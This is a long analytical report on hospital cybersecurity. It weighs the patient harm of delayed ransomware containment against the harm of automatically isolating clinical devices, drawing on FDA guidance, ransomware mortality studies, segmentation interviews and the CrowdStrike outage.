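Wards can rehearse during planned interruptions. The FDA reports that GE told hospitals to reboot the system during annual maintenance because of a fault in an earlier version that appeared only after 425 days of continuous use. During such a reboot, a ward could practise its fallback, timing how long staff take to set up other monitoring and counting how many nurses they need. Repeating the exercise at night, when fewer people are on duty, would be more useful.

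### What the FDA recommends for new devices

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for much of the information that hospitals would need in advance. It recommends that they specify how well each component can function when cut off from the rest of the system, including for long periods. It also recommends that they design devices to withstand network outages, scans and floods of traffic, and to protect critical functions even after an attacker has partly compromised the device. The labelling could describe any backup mode and how the device responds when it detects something abnormal.

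The agency also asks manufacturers to consider attacks that could harm several patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient.

Manufacturers still face part of the dilemma when they design a device. The FDA guidance says they should weigh benefit against risk when deciding whether a security event should change the device's normal functions, and check that a measure against one kind of risk does not create another. For example, the designers of a monitor that disconnected itself whenever it detected an attack would have to consider the alarms that the central station would miss.

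Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* how manufacturers can overlook such effects. Separate teams often assess safety and security, with different records and review schedules. Manufacturers may then add security measures late in development, and these may interact with safety measures in ways nobody anticipated. The researchers argue that merging the two assessments does not solve this, because safety engineers estimate the probability of accidents, and past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks when attackers adapt.

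Pohjosaho and colleagues' framework keeps the security and safety assessments separate but links them. A security flaw that could endanger a patient also enters the safety assessment. There, the ease of exploiting the flaw is used as a proxy for the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and the ability of staff to notice the attack in time is used as a proxy for the chance that the situation leads to harm. The researchers have applied the framework in industry, but it covers software development by manufacturers. A hospital that adds automatic isolation years later would need a similar check of its own.

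The FDA's resilience advice is not new. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reissued the guidance to update its references to a quality regulation. The advice is not binding, although US law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit security information when they seek permission to sell them. The FDA also recommends no minimum time for which a device should work offline. A manufacturer could therefore disclose that a component does nothing without a network, which would help a hospital plan but would not make disconnection safer.

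### Simulating an outage before it happens

A US research project called SHIELD aims to estimate how an outage would affect a hospital department. Knowing that a scanner can work offline is not enough to predict this. SHIELD is part of UPGRADE, a programme to help hospital technology teams detect and fix cyber threats, run by ARPA-H, a biomedical funding agency within the US health department. The scanner maker Siemens Healthineers leads SHIELD, which Hodson (2026) describes in the cardiology trade publication DAIC. The first phase has a budget of $6.9 million.

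SHIELD's researchers plan to use large-scale medical records to simulate how patients, staff and equipment interact, especially in imaging and laboratories. They would then remove a device from the simulation and estimate the effect on care. The tool is meant to recommend which flaws to fix first, when to fix them, and how to rearrange staff, equipment and appointments in the meantime. If a scanner has to go offline, it might suggest sending patients to another department.

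Such estimates could help hospitals set *C*, which they otherwise have to guess. They would probably be more useful for scheduled work than for a sudden alert in intensive care, since past records would not show the state of the ward at the time. The project also concentrates on planned fixes. Siemens Healthineers says hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to equipment, partly because clinical staff fear disruption. Hodson reports plans, not results, and closely follows the company's own description. The team intends to work with hospitals ranging from advanced centres to poorly resourced rural ones, which would be a useful test of whether the advice is practical.

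### What hinders segmentation

Hospitals can divide their networks without waiting for better devices, but it takes considerable work. Johansson and colleagues interviewed 18 staff of Region Skåne, a public body in southern Sweden that employs about 34,000 people, mostly in health care. The region was already segmenting its network after several security incidents. Nine participants worked in information technology and nine in medical technology. They met in three mixed groups for about 90 minutes and discussed the advantages of segmenting medical devices and their concerns about it.

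Participants expected segmentation to limit infections and protect old applications that lacked their own protections. One described being able to shut off an infected segment completely. Participants also expected higher costs, more firewalls to manage and longer waits for network changes. Staff and suppliers would need to know more about how devices communicate. One participant said that suppliers do not always know which ports their own applications use. Without that information, a hospital has to choose between a strict boundary that might interrupt care and a loose one that might let an attack through.

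Older devices made this worse. Participants feared that these devices would need so many openings between segments that the benefits of segmentation would disappear. A hospital could then have a nominally segmented network that gave an attacker nearly as many routes as before.

The study records what staff expected and does not measure what segmentation cost or how many attacks it stopped. It covers one region, predates the current generation of AI tools, and includes no nurses or doctors, who might have raised other problems. But the participants were doing the work, and their complaint about suppliers supports the FDA's suggestion that manufacturers list each device's ports and destinations.

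### Old equipment and functions that need a network

The main objection is that attacks will come before hospitals have replaced all the devices that cannot be disconnected safely. Sher Baig put the working life of connected devices at 15 to 20 years, so a hospital that buys only well-designed equipment from now on could still have such devices in the 2040s. Product designs last a long time too. Abiomed's parent company says Impella controllers have been in clinical use for more than 15 years, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall for Johnson & Johnson devices due to cybersecurity risk*.

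Supporters can reply that only some of the measures require new devices.

| Measure | Can a hospital use it with old equipment? | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Zones based on clinical function | Yes, but old devices may need many openings | *L*, and *C* if local feeds stay inside the zone |
| List of permitted traffic | Yes, if someone knows what the device needs | *L* |
| Blocking known attacks on the network | Yes, for attacks the system recognises | *L* |
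| Separate network and therapy modules | No, the manufacturer has to build them in | *C*, and the harm an intruder can do |
| Local alarms | If the device has them and staff can hear them | *C* |
| Safe degraded mode | Usually only if the manufacturer provides it | *C* |
| Rehearsed fallback | Yes, if there are enough staff | *C* |

The measures available for old equipment mostly reduce *L*, which gives people more time to decide. They do less to reduce *C*, apart from the rehearsed fallback and, in some cases, the choice of zones. A hospital with old devices may therefore become better at containing attacks well before it can disconnect those devices safely.

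Another objection is that some functions cannot work offline, however well designed. A central screen needs signals from other rooms. In telemetry, a patient wears a transmitter while staff watch the readings elsewhere. MassDevice reports that GE once warned of safety issues that could arise when the transmitter and server in its ApexPro telemetry system lost contact. Making every device independent would also remove functions that may help patients, such as the early warnings GE claims for Portrait Mobile.

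For these functions, supporters can aim to preserve the necessary connection instead of eliminating it. If the monitors and the central workstation are in one network zone, a hospital can cut the zone's outside connections without losing the central display. This works only if the attacker is outside the zone. In the 3 a.m. example, the workstation is suspected of being compromised, so isolating the zone protects the rest of the hospital but leaves a possible attacker connected to the monitors.

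A second display, on a different computer that receives the monitors' signals by a separate route, would let staff isolate the workstation with much less risk. The hospital would have to pay for it and keep the same attack from reaching both computers. Until the unit has a second display, or has shown that its night staff can manage without one, the hospital needs a rule for who or what may disconnect the workstation.

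## How much harm does waiting do?

The dispute over whether software should isolate a device on its own or wait for a human decision depends largely on *L*, the harm that isolating the device immediately, instead of after a 20-minute review, would prevent in a real attack. Researchers have measured the harm of whole ransomware attacks, which can disrupt a hospital for weeks, and found it to be large. There is much less evidence on how much of that harm a faster response would prevent.

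### Deaths among patients already in hospital

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. An earlier version of the paper, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021.

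Neprash and colleagues compared deaths among patients still in each attacked hospital when staff discovered the attack with deaths among patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended. Patients in hospital on any given day are sicker on average than those who have recently left, so the study made the same comparison at similar hospitals that had not been attacked. These were in the same state but a different referral region, an area whose patients usually go to the same hospitals for specialised care. The estimated effect of the attack is the extra difference in deaths at the attacked hospitals. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a comparison group of hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

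The method assumes that the date of an attack is unrelated to how ill a hospital's patients are. Neprash and colleagues tested ten characteristics of the hospitals and their patients, including recent death rates, and none clearly predicted when an attack would come.

About 3.7% of the patients in the main sample died in hospital. The table gives the estimated rise in percentage points, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

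| Patients and comparison | Estimated rise in deaths | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals, against similar hospitals in the same state | 1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Attacked hospitals, against hospitals attacked later | 1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| First comparison without the two largest attacks | 1.15 points | 0.0 to 2.3 |
| Unattacked hospitals in the same referral region | 0.13 points | −0.2 to 0.4 |
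| Nearest unattacked hospital | 0.03 points | −0.9 to 0.9 |

This is fairly good evidence that ransomware kills patients, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first comparison, the death rate could plausibly have risen by anywhere from about a tenth to more than half.

It is also unclear how much the attacks shortened patients' lives. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, or the 30-day estimate may have been too imprecise to show a rise. Hospitals without working systems may also have been slower to send dying patients home or to a hospice, so that some of the extra deaths in hospital would otherwise have happened elsewhere.

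McGlave and colleagues also analyzed 31 severe attacks separately, where news reports described hospitals turning ambulances away or delaying scheduled care. Deaths rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points in these attacks, compared with 0.77 to 1.2 points across all attacks. The overall estimates changed before publication, so the exact gap is uncertain. But if worse disruption kills more patients, keeping an attack small should save some of them. The finding supports fast containment only indirectly, because an attack can be mild for other reasons, such as criminals stealing records but encrypting very little.

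*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a September 2026 review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues, reports two more results from Neprash's team. The effect was larger for patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses, and the attacks killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years. If the published study covers about 74 attacks, as the earlier version did, that is roughly one death per attack. The full toll would be higher, because the estimate excludes patients without Medicare and nonfatal injuries.

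### Patients sent to other hospitals

An attack also affects nearby hospitals that were not targeted. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in the San Diego area, close to four hospitals under a month-long ransomware attack. They compared a total of 19,857 visits across three four-week periods before, during and after the attack.

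Average daily visits rose from 218 to 251 during the attack, and ambulance arrivals rose by 35%. The median wait for a room went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Across the county, the total time that emergency departments turned ambulances away rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47.

Stroke patients need treatment quickly, and several of the attacked hospitals were stroke centres. The two neighbouring departments activated their stroke teams 103 times during the attack, up from 59 before it, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. Staff coped well by the usual measure, the median time from arrival to a brain scan, which was 18 minutes compared with 19 before the attack. However, that measure starts at arrival, so it leaves out any time patients lost because their ambulance had to bypass the nearest stroke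 centre.

Dameff and colleagues had no comparison region, so a seasonal change or a wave of infections could explain part of the increase. They measured crowding and delay, and the study does not show whether more patients died.

The most alarming figure comes from a study by Pham and colleagues, cited by Straw and colleagues, of cardiac arrests at hospitals near an attacked one. Among patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. Crowding could plausibly contribute, because a delay of a few minutes can affect survival. But one such survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%. If the groups were that small, a few different outcomes would change the result considerably, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

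This result is compatible with the table, which shows no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The table covers patients who already had a bed there when the attack began, while Pham and colleagues studied emergencies. McGlave and colleagues also found no rise among Medicare patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals during the first week. But an average over all admissions could miss severe harm to a small group, and the range for the nearest hospital is too wide to rule out a sizeable increase.

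A third study supports the finding that patients move elsewhere. In *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), Rahi Abouk and David Powell examined eight disruptive attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits and admissions fell temporarily at the attacked hospitals and, as Straw and colleagues note, rose at nearby ones. Abouk and Powell did not study patients' health.

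Moving patients to another hospital is harder in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite a finding by Neprash's team that the distance and travel time to the nearest hospital that had not been attacked were four to seven times greater for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones. An outage may therefore do more harm at a rural hospital, and preventing one may be more valuable there. Rural hospitals may also be less able to pay for overnight security staff.

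### Harm that starts at once and harm that builds up

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. They compiled 316 reports of harm from the two sources. They could not combine the studies into one estimate because some counted cancelled appointments, others measured survival, and 40 were qualitative. The reports show what kinds of harm can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

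Some harms start within minutes of an outage, and others take days or weeks. Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries suffer almost immediately if a scan or blood test is late. In one post, a staff member described a four-hour delay to troponin results, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. Harm to cancer patients builds up more slowly. At one cancer service, visits for drug infusions initially fell by 63%. Elsewhere, patients partway through radiotherapy risked their tumours growing back during the interruption.

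Preventing an outage would protect both cancer patients and stroke patients. Shortening one from three weeks to two would help many cancer patients but would come too late for someone who had a stroke on the first day.

The reports probably miss some harm. Some staff said on Reddit that their hospitals had discouraged them from reporting problems, and an attack can also disable incident-reporting software. Clinicians on the research team checked each post for relevance, but an anonymous post is still weak evidence that the attack caused a particular death.

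### Fast and slow containment

These studies compare attacked hospitals with unattacked ones, or the weeks of an attack with the weeks before it. None compares hospitals that contained an attack quickly with hospitals that contained it slowly. Their results therefore describe the harm of an attack given each hospital's response, and a hospital cannot determine *L* from them.

One reason is that McGlave and colleagues count from the day the hospital discovered the attack, which was typically the day the criminals encrypted data or disabled systems and demanded money. A decision about an early alert, such as the one for the workstation, would usually come before that day. The data do not show how many of these attacks set off an alert that staff could have acted on, or how long any such alert went unanswered.

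Successful containment is also hard to find in the data. If a hospital stops an intruder at one workstation, there may be no outage, no news report and no entry in a database of ransomware attacks. TechTarget reports that Abouk and Powell left out one attack because it was not disruptive, and acknowledged that the exclusion might modestly overstate the harm. Leaving it out was reasonable for a study of disruption, but a study of containment would need such cases.

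Some of the measured harm may also come from the response to an attack. Billing data don't distinguish a hospital that switches off its own record system as a precaution from one whose records criminals encrypted. Research on data breaches also suggests that the response may do harm. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (Lung, 2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which more heart-attack patients died within 30 days of admission or treatment after their hospital had suffered a breach, and notes that repairing security can slow work while staff learn new systems. Research of this kind counts breaches as minor as a misplaced laptop, according to McGlave and colleagues, so outages are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But hospitals that suffer breaches may also differ from others in ways that affect care.

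Of these cases, WannaCry, the 2017 attack that reached many English hospitals, comes closest to a large attack that ended quickly. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% a day at infected hospitals, while total activity across the health service did not change significantly. That fall is much smaller than the 17–24% in the American study, but the speed of containment may not be the reason. The attacks used different software, and the researchers measured activity differently in two very different health systems. The WannaCry study counted deaths only in emergency departments, so it cannot show what happened to patients on the wards.

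Security companies have the opposite gap in their data. They publish figures on how fast attackers spread and defenders respond, but not on what happens to patients. Patel and colleagues connected delay with clinical harm, but only in a simulation. Incident reviews, insurers' files and official investigations would be more useful if they recorded what happened on the wards alongside the timeline of the attack.

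### Minutes on one device and days without a hospital

The studies measure outages that last for days, while the dispute is about a delay of minutes on one device. Isolating the workstation 20 minutes sooner helps patients if it stops the attacker from reaching the servers that the rest of the hospital depends on. Shortening a three-week recovery by 20 minutes would not matter to them. *L* therefore depends mostly on how much the delay raises the chance of a hospital-wide outage.

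Let *H* be the average harm of such an outage, and let *q* be the amount by which isolating now, instead of after the review, lowers its probability when the alert is true. If harm to the workstation itself is small by comparison:

*L* ≈ *q* × *H*

The work by Neprash's team gives a rough value of one death for *H*, which is probably too low because it omits many patients and includes some mild attacks. None of the studies gives a value for *q*. If, for illustration, 20 minutes without the central screen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death, then *C*, the harm of disconnection, is 0.001 deaths. Under the rule for proportionate response, the system should isolate the device at once if the probability that the alert is true exceeds *C*/*L*.

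| If acting now lowers the chance of an outage by (*q*) | Deaths averted if the alert is true (*L*) | Isolate at once if the alert's probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 | Never |

Even when the average harm from an outage is the same, the right policy ranges from isolating the workstation on a weak suspicion to always waiting for the review. Evidence that ransomware kills patients therefore does not alone settle whether software should isolate the workstation. Doubling *H* would halve the first two thresholds, but a better estimate of *q* could change them far more.

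*q* would also vary during an attack. Intruders often spend hours or days on a network before they encrypt anything, so a 20-minute wait early on may change little, but the same wait as encryption starts could lead to the loss of the laboratory system. If the attacker already controls other machines, isolating the workstation may not prevent the outage. A hospital should therefore worry more about delay when the alert shows active encryption or an attempt to reach a central server than when it shows only an unfamiliar internet address.

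### What a decisive study would need

The most direct test would compare containment times and patient outcomes across many incidents. For each incident, researchers would need the time of the first reliable alert, the time of isolation and the number of machines the attacker controlled at both points. They would also need to record which systems the attacker disabled and which the hospital switched off itself. The sample would have to include intrusions that never became outages, so hospitals or their security companies would need to disclose them.

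Comparing patient outcomes between hospitals that respond to attacks quickly and those that respond slowly could mislead. The faster hospitals may be richer and better staffed, so their patients might do better anyway. Some attacks are also easier to contain because the attacker is less skilled. Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing each hospital's outcomes before and after it introduced automatic isolation.

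Deaths alone would probably be too rare to show whether faster containment reduces harm. Suppose researchers split the 74 attacks into a fast half and a slow half, and fast containment halved the rise in deaths. With an average rise of 1.27 points, the two groups would differ by about 0.85 points. Judging from the precision of Neprash and colleagues' main estimate, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.88 points, so the study could easily miss it. Researchers would need roughly 600 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting it. Delayed laboratory results, missed doses and hours of ambulance diversion are more common than deaths, so a study of those outcomes could need fewer incidents.

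Neprash's team is starting a project that could supply part of this. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a $2.4 million award from the US National Institutes of Health to study the long-term effects of attacks on rural hospitals and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. The researchers will again combine Medicare data with their database of attacks, and will also survey doctors at attacked hospitals about what helped care continue. The announcement does not mention containment times. If hospitals or their security companies supplied those times, the researchers could begin to compare fast and slow responses.

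A hospital group could produce stronger evidence by introducing automatic isolation at its sites in random order, starting with office computers. Sites still waiting for the software would be the comparison. The group would count wrongful isolations and delays to care as well as attacks stopped, and could extend the trial to clinical devices if the early results were good.

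## How much harm does disconnection do?

*C* is the harm of having a device disconnected while staff review an alert. Disconnection harms a patient only if the network was carrying something the patient needed and staff could not replace it in time. Most of the evidence about *C* is indirect, coming from how equipment behaves offline, accidents with security software, and hospitals and suppliers that cut connections themselves during attacks.

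### Effects by type of device

The table describes typical equipment. Individual models can behave differently.

| Equipment | What stops | What normally continues | Fallback | How soon a patient could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Remote programming, automatic charting, drug-library updates | The infusion and the pump's own alarms | Program and chart by hand | Usually at the next dose change, if someone enters it wrongly |
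| Bedside monitor | Its feed to the central screen and the patient's record | Measurement and local alarms | A nurse within sight or hearing | Minutes, if nobody hears the alarm |
| Central station | The shared display and alarms for a whole unit | The bedside monitors | Staff at the beds, or a second display | Minutes |
| Ventilator | Remote alarms, readings sent to the record | Ventilation and local alarms | Staff in or near the room | Minutes, if an alarm goes unheard |
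| Scanner and image archive | Image transfer, access to earlier images | Scanning | Read images at the scanner, carry them on discs | Minutes for a stroke, days or longer for routine scans |
| Laboratory system | Electronic orders and results | Often the analysers themselves | Telephone and paper | Minutes to hours |
| Drug cabinet | New orders, and sometimes staff logins | Storage of the drugs | Manual opening, or delivery from the pharmacy | Minutes for an emergency drug |
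| Radiotherapy machine | Treatment plans, dose records, some safety checks | Radiation delivery on some models | A locally stored plan, or another hospital | Usually days |

A disconnected infusion pump keeps pumping but loses some safeguards. In TechNation, a trade magazine, Juuso Leinonen of ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical devices, lists automatic programming, automatic charting and remote updates to the drug library as functions that a network adds. These functions need good wireless coverage wherever the pump goes, so pumps presumably lose their connection occasionally in ordinary use. A short isolation might look much the same to a nurse. The risk rises when the nurse has to change a dose. Intensive care units often leave dose calculations to computers, as Straw and colleagues note, and losing those computers makes medication errors more likely.

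Stopping a pump is far more dangerous than disconnecting it. *Medfusion 400 Issues Interventions* (UNC School of Medicine, 2022) describes a fault that makes a pump wrongly detect an alarm failure and stop the infusion. The notice tells staff to keep backup pumps ready wherever an interruption could cause serious injury or death. It also describes a battery fault that can follow excessive wireless activity, so leaving a pump on a network that an attacker has flooded with traffic may also carry some risk.

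Disconnecting a monitor is more urgent because staff rely on it to learn that a patient needs help. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a system in which bedside monitors store their readings when they lose their connection to the server and send them when it returns. The system loses readings from a wireless transport monitor when the patient wearing it moves out of range. Stored readings complete the patient's record, but they do not help a patient who deteriorated while nobody was watching.

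Patients can die when alarms are missed or mishandled. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites FDA figures of 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. It also cites 98 serious alarm-related events from 2009 to 2012, 80 of them fatal, in a database kept by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. These counts do not concern isolation, and the causes the review lists for telemetry incidents include flat batteries and badly attached leads. However, the review reports that a substantial share of patients on telemetry do not meet the criteria for continuous monitoring. Losing the central screen for 20 minutes would probably not harm these patients, but security software cannot identify them from network traffic.

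Central monitoring can also fail without an attack. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* is a case report on a heart intensive care unit that lost its central patient data on January 18, 2026. Maternity units face a similar danger. Lung describes a birth at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama where staff, using paper charts because of a cyberattack, missed an abnormal fetal heart rate, which allegedly led to the baby's death.

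A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how *C* might grow for the intensive care workstation. Suppose that once every two days a patient on the unit has an emergency that staff would notice late without the central screen, and that one in ten of those delays kills the patient. Two days contain 144 periods of 20 minutes, so a 20-minute isolation would cause about 0.0007 deaths on average, close to the 0.001 assumed in the earlier example. If nobody released the workstation from 3 a.m. until 7 a.m., the figure would be 12 times as high, or about 0.008. The harm would grow roughly in line with the time offline and the number of patients on the screen, unless staff used the time to set up a fallback.

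A ventilator normally keeps working without a network, so the danger again is an alarm that nobody hears. Lung advises perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines, to keep downtime procedures on paper, practise them, and be able to support a patient without connected technology. The same advice would suit most life-support equipment. Straw and colleagues include anaesthetic machines among the equipment that hospitals lost in attacks, but they do not distinguish machines that lost a connection from machines that stopped working, so a hospital cannot use their list to predict what isolation would do to an anaesthetic machine.

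When a scanner is offline, radiologists may have to read images at the scanner itself, according to Siochi, Balter and colleagues (2025) in *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper by medical physicists. A hospital that relies on a remote radiologist overnight could therefore have a working scanner but nobody to interpret a stroke patient's scan.

When the archive is cut off, staff also lose access to earlier images and notes. Straw and colleagues cite a warning that spinal surgeons without access to scans might operate at the wrong level of the spine. In a post they collected, staff could not check whether patients were allergic to the contrast dye used in CT scans. A 20-minute isolation might only postpone a planned operation, but it could be dangerous if it began during one.

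Laboratory outages can make results wrong as well as late. Staff at one laboratory reported more specimens with incorrect names and case numbers during an attack, according to Straw and colleagues. Late results are especially risky for cancer patients on high doses of methotrexate, a toxic drug that requires close monitoring. *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* also links the loss of pharmacy systems to medication errors.

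Staff need an order and a way to open the drug cabinet, even when it is a few steps from the patient. One clinician wrote on Reddit that during a cyberattack it took six hours to move a dying patient to comfort care and get morphine orders. A cabinet that staff can open by hand would shorten the delay for an emergency drug, but they would still need an order and an allergy check.

Radiotherapy machines can work offline, but sometimes less safely. Siochi and colleagues describe one model of linear accelerator, the machine that delivers most radiotherapy, with a "file mode" that lets staff treat a patient from a locally stored plan. Staff can also enter the settings by hand in service mode, which is meant for engineers, but they may then lose several safety checks.

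Two machines in the same organisation can also differ in how well they work when disconnected. When ransomware hit the Provision Center for Proton Therapy, its linear accelerator could not treat patients on its own, but its proton system could. Systems began to fail on a Monday, and by Friday the centre was treating 40 proton patients a day. Staff watched patients through their own webcams, with cables run under the treatment-room doors. In this mode the proton system lacked some of its usual safety interlocks, so the centre asked patients to consent to treatment without them. *C* must therefore include the risk of the fallback as well as the harm of going without the device.

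### When security software interrupted care

On February 8, 2016, an anti-malware scan interrupted a heart catheterisation at a US hospital without isolating any device. *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* (Alder, 2016) reports that a monitor screen went black during the procedure, in which doctors pass a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart. The screen was part of a Merge Hemo system, which displays and records the patient's vital signs, and its computer had lost contact with the rest of the system. The team waited about five minutes for the application to restart while the patient lay sedated, then finished the procedure. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, reports no harm to the patient.

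The cause was an hourly antivirus scan of the computer, according to the event report quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*. Merge had instructed customers to scan only vulnerable files and skip medical images and patient data, but this hospital's software scanned everything. Healthcare Dive reports that an investigation attributed the failure to customer error. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Merge filed the event report, so the monitor's manufacturer may also have been the one that blamed the customer.

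In April 2016 Merge began warning users of a second product, its eye-imaging systems, that an antivirus scan might mistake a newly captured image for an unwanted file and permanently delete it. Up to 1,627 sites had affected versions, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017). The recall notice does not give the number of images lost. A patient whose image was deleted might need another appointment, and a repeat image could not show how the eye had looked on the first visit.

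Neither case involved an AI decision. The scans at the catheterisation laboratory ran on a timer, and the eye-imaging problem was an ordinary false detection. But the black screen resembles what isolation could do, because the monitor's computer lost its link to another part of the system during a procedure. The scans ran whether or not a patient was on the table, and isolation software would make the same mistake unless it had that information.

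In this case, Merge had specified which files to leave alone, but the hospital's configuration did not follow the instructions. A list of devices that software must not isolate could fail in the same way. An analyst can release an isolated computer in seconds, but the clinical application may take longer to recover. If a Merge Hemo system had to restart after a two-minute isolation, the team might be without the screen for seven minutes.

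Isolation has one advantage over these accidents because the software records what it did. The team in the catheterisation laboratory had to work out why the screen had gone black. Isolation software could alert the analyst at once and send a message to the room, provided the message did not depend on the connection the software had just cut.

### A faulty update at hundreds of hospitals

The largest disruption from security software came on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its security product for business computers. Windows machines that installed it crashed, and many needed repair by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, estimated the effect on US hospitals by scanning hospital systems from the internet rather than asking the hospitals. They were already running these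 scans for a project to detect ransomware attacks, so they had data from before, during and after the outage.

The study covered hospitals that use Epic's patient record software. Every three hours, the researchers checked which of a hospital's public internet addresses responded. They counted the hospital as disrupted if the number responding differed by at least two standard deviations from its usual level over the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours, a separate scan tested the interfaces that let outside programs exchange data with patient records.

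Tully and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). They found 1,098 affected services and sorted them by hand, using web pages and other public information. They classified 239 services (21.8%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, fetal monitoring and access to patient records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The rest were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

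Most systems were back the same day. Tully and colleagues report that 321 services (58.1%) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8%) took more than 48 hours. These percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans flagged, rather than 1,098, so the figures probably count hospitals instead of services. In the separate scan of record interfaces, the median outage was 5.1 hours.

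CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). The company objected that the researchers had not checked with hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed or were really down. CrowdStrike has an interest in a lower estimate, but its objection has some merit, since Tully and colleagues acknowledge that an unresponsive internet address is only a proxy for a system that clinicians cannot use.

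The evidence for a surge in outages is better than the evidence for its exact size. The record interfaces had 128 outages on the day, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before. The address scans flagged most of the 759 hospitals, but the paper doesn't report how many they flagged on ordinary days, so some of those hospitals might have crossed the threshold anyway.

The study did not measure patient outcomes. *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), published by the American Hospital Association on the day of the outage, reported that some hospitals had noticed little or no effect, while others had delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Neither source shows whether the outage injured or killed anyone.

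*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is ECU Health's own account of the night. The group, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its roughly 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but technicians had to repair 729 in person.

The first reports came in at 1:30 a.m., but the technology executive on call did not hear about them until 3:40. The group opened its command centre at 5:30 and sent its first system-wide email about the response at 8:20. Informaticists, staff who work between the clinical and technical teams, called every unit manager or charge nurse and then went to the wards. They put sticky notes on broken machines so that nobody reported one twice.

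The electronic record itself stayed up, partly because few people were using it at that hour. Many clinical staff had recently been issued mobile phones that still worked, so they could give medication even when the nearby workstation had crashed. Dennis and colleagues conclude that care continued with minimal disruption. They were describing their own organisation's response, and one with fewer staff or no phones might have fared worse.

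A faulty update is an imperfect guide to the effects of isolation. A crash stops everything on the computer, while isolation leaves local functions running. Technicians had to visit hundreds of ECU Health's machines after the update, but an analyst can usually release an isolated machine from a console. The update also affected machines regardless of whether they looked suspicious, whereas security software acting on a wrong detection might isolate exactly the old and unusual devices that are hardest for a ward to replace.

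The outage is mainly useful for showing how widely one error can spread. It reached hundreds of hospitals because they all trusted the same supplier. If a supplier's new detection rule mistook the normal traffic of a popular central station for an attack, software could isolate that model in many hospitals within minutes. Nurses might manage with one blank screen by borrowing staff from the next unit, but not if that unit had lost its screen too. Suppliers could reduce the risk by introducing new rules at a few sites first, and hospitals could also reduce it by limiting how many devices the software can isolate without approval.

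### Hospitals and suppliers that cut the connection themselves

People have also disconnected hospitals on purpose. When staff at the University of Vermont Medical Center realised in October 2020 that they were under attack, they shut down the internet and electronic records across the whole hospital network, as Siochi and colleagues report. The hospital lost phones, email, scans, pathology and pharmacy systems. Radiotherapy patients arrived for cancelled treatments because staff no longer had the contact details to warn them.

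Reconnecting took far longer than disconnecting. Staff had to restore servers while investigators examined them. The electronic record returned after about a month and radiology viewing after 40 days. The radiotherapy department treated some simple cases offline, with a physicist at the machine, and within two weeks it was treating patients through a temporary system that staff had built.

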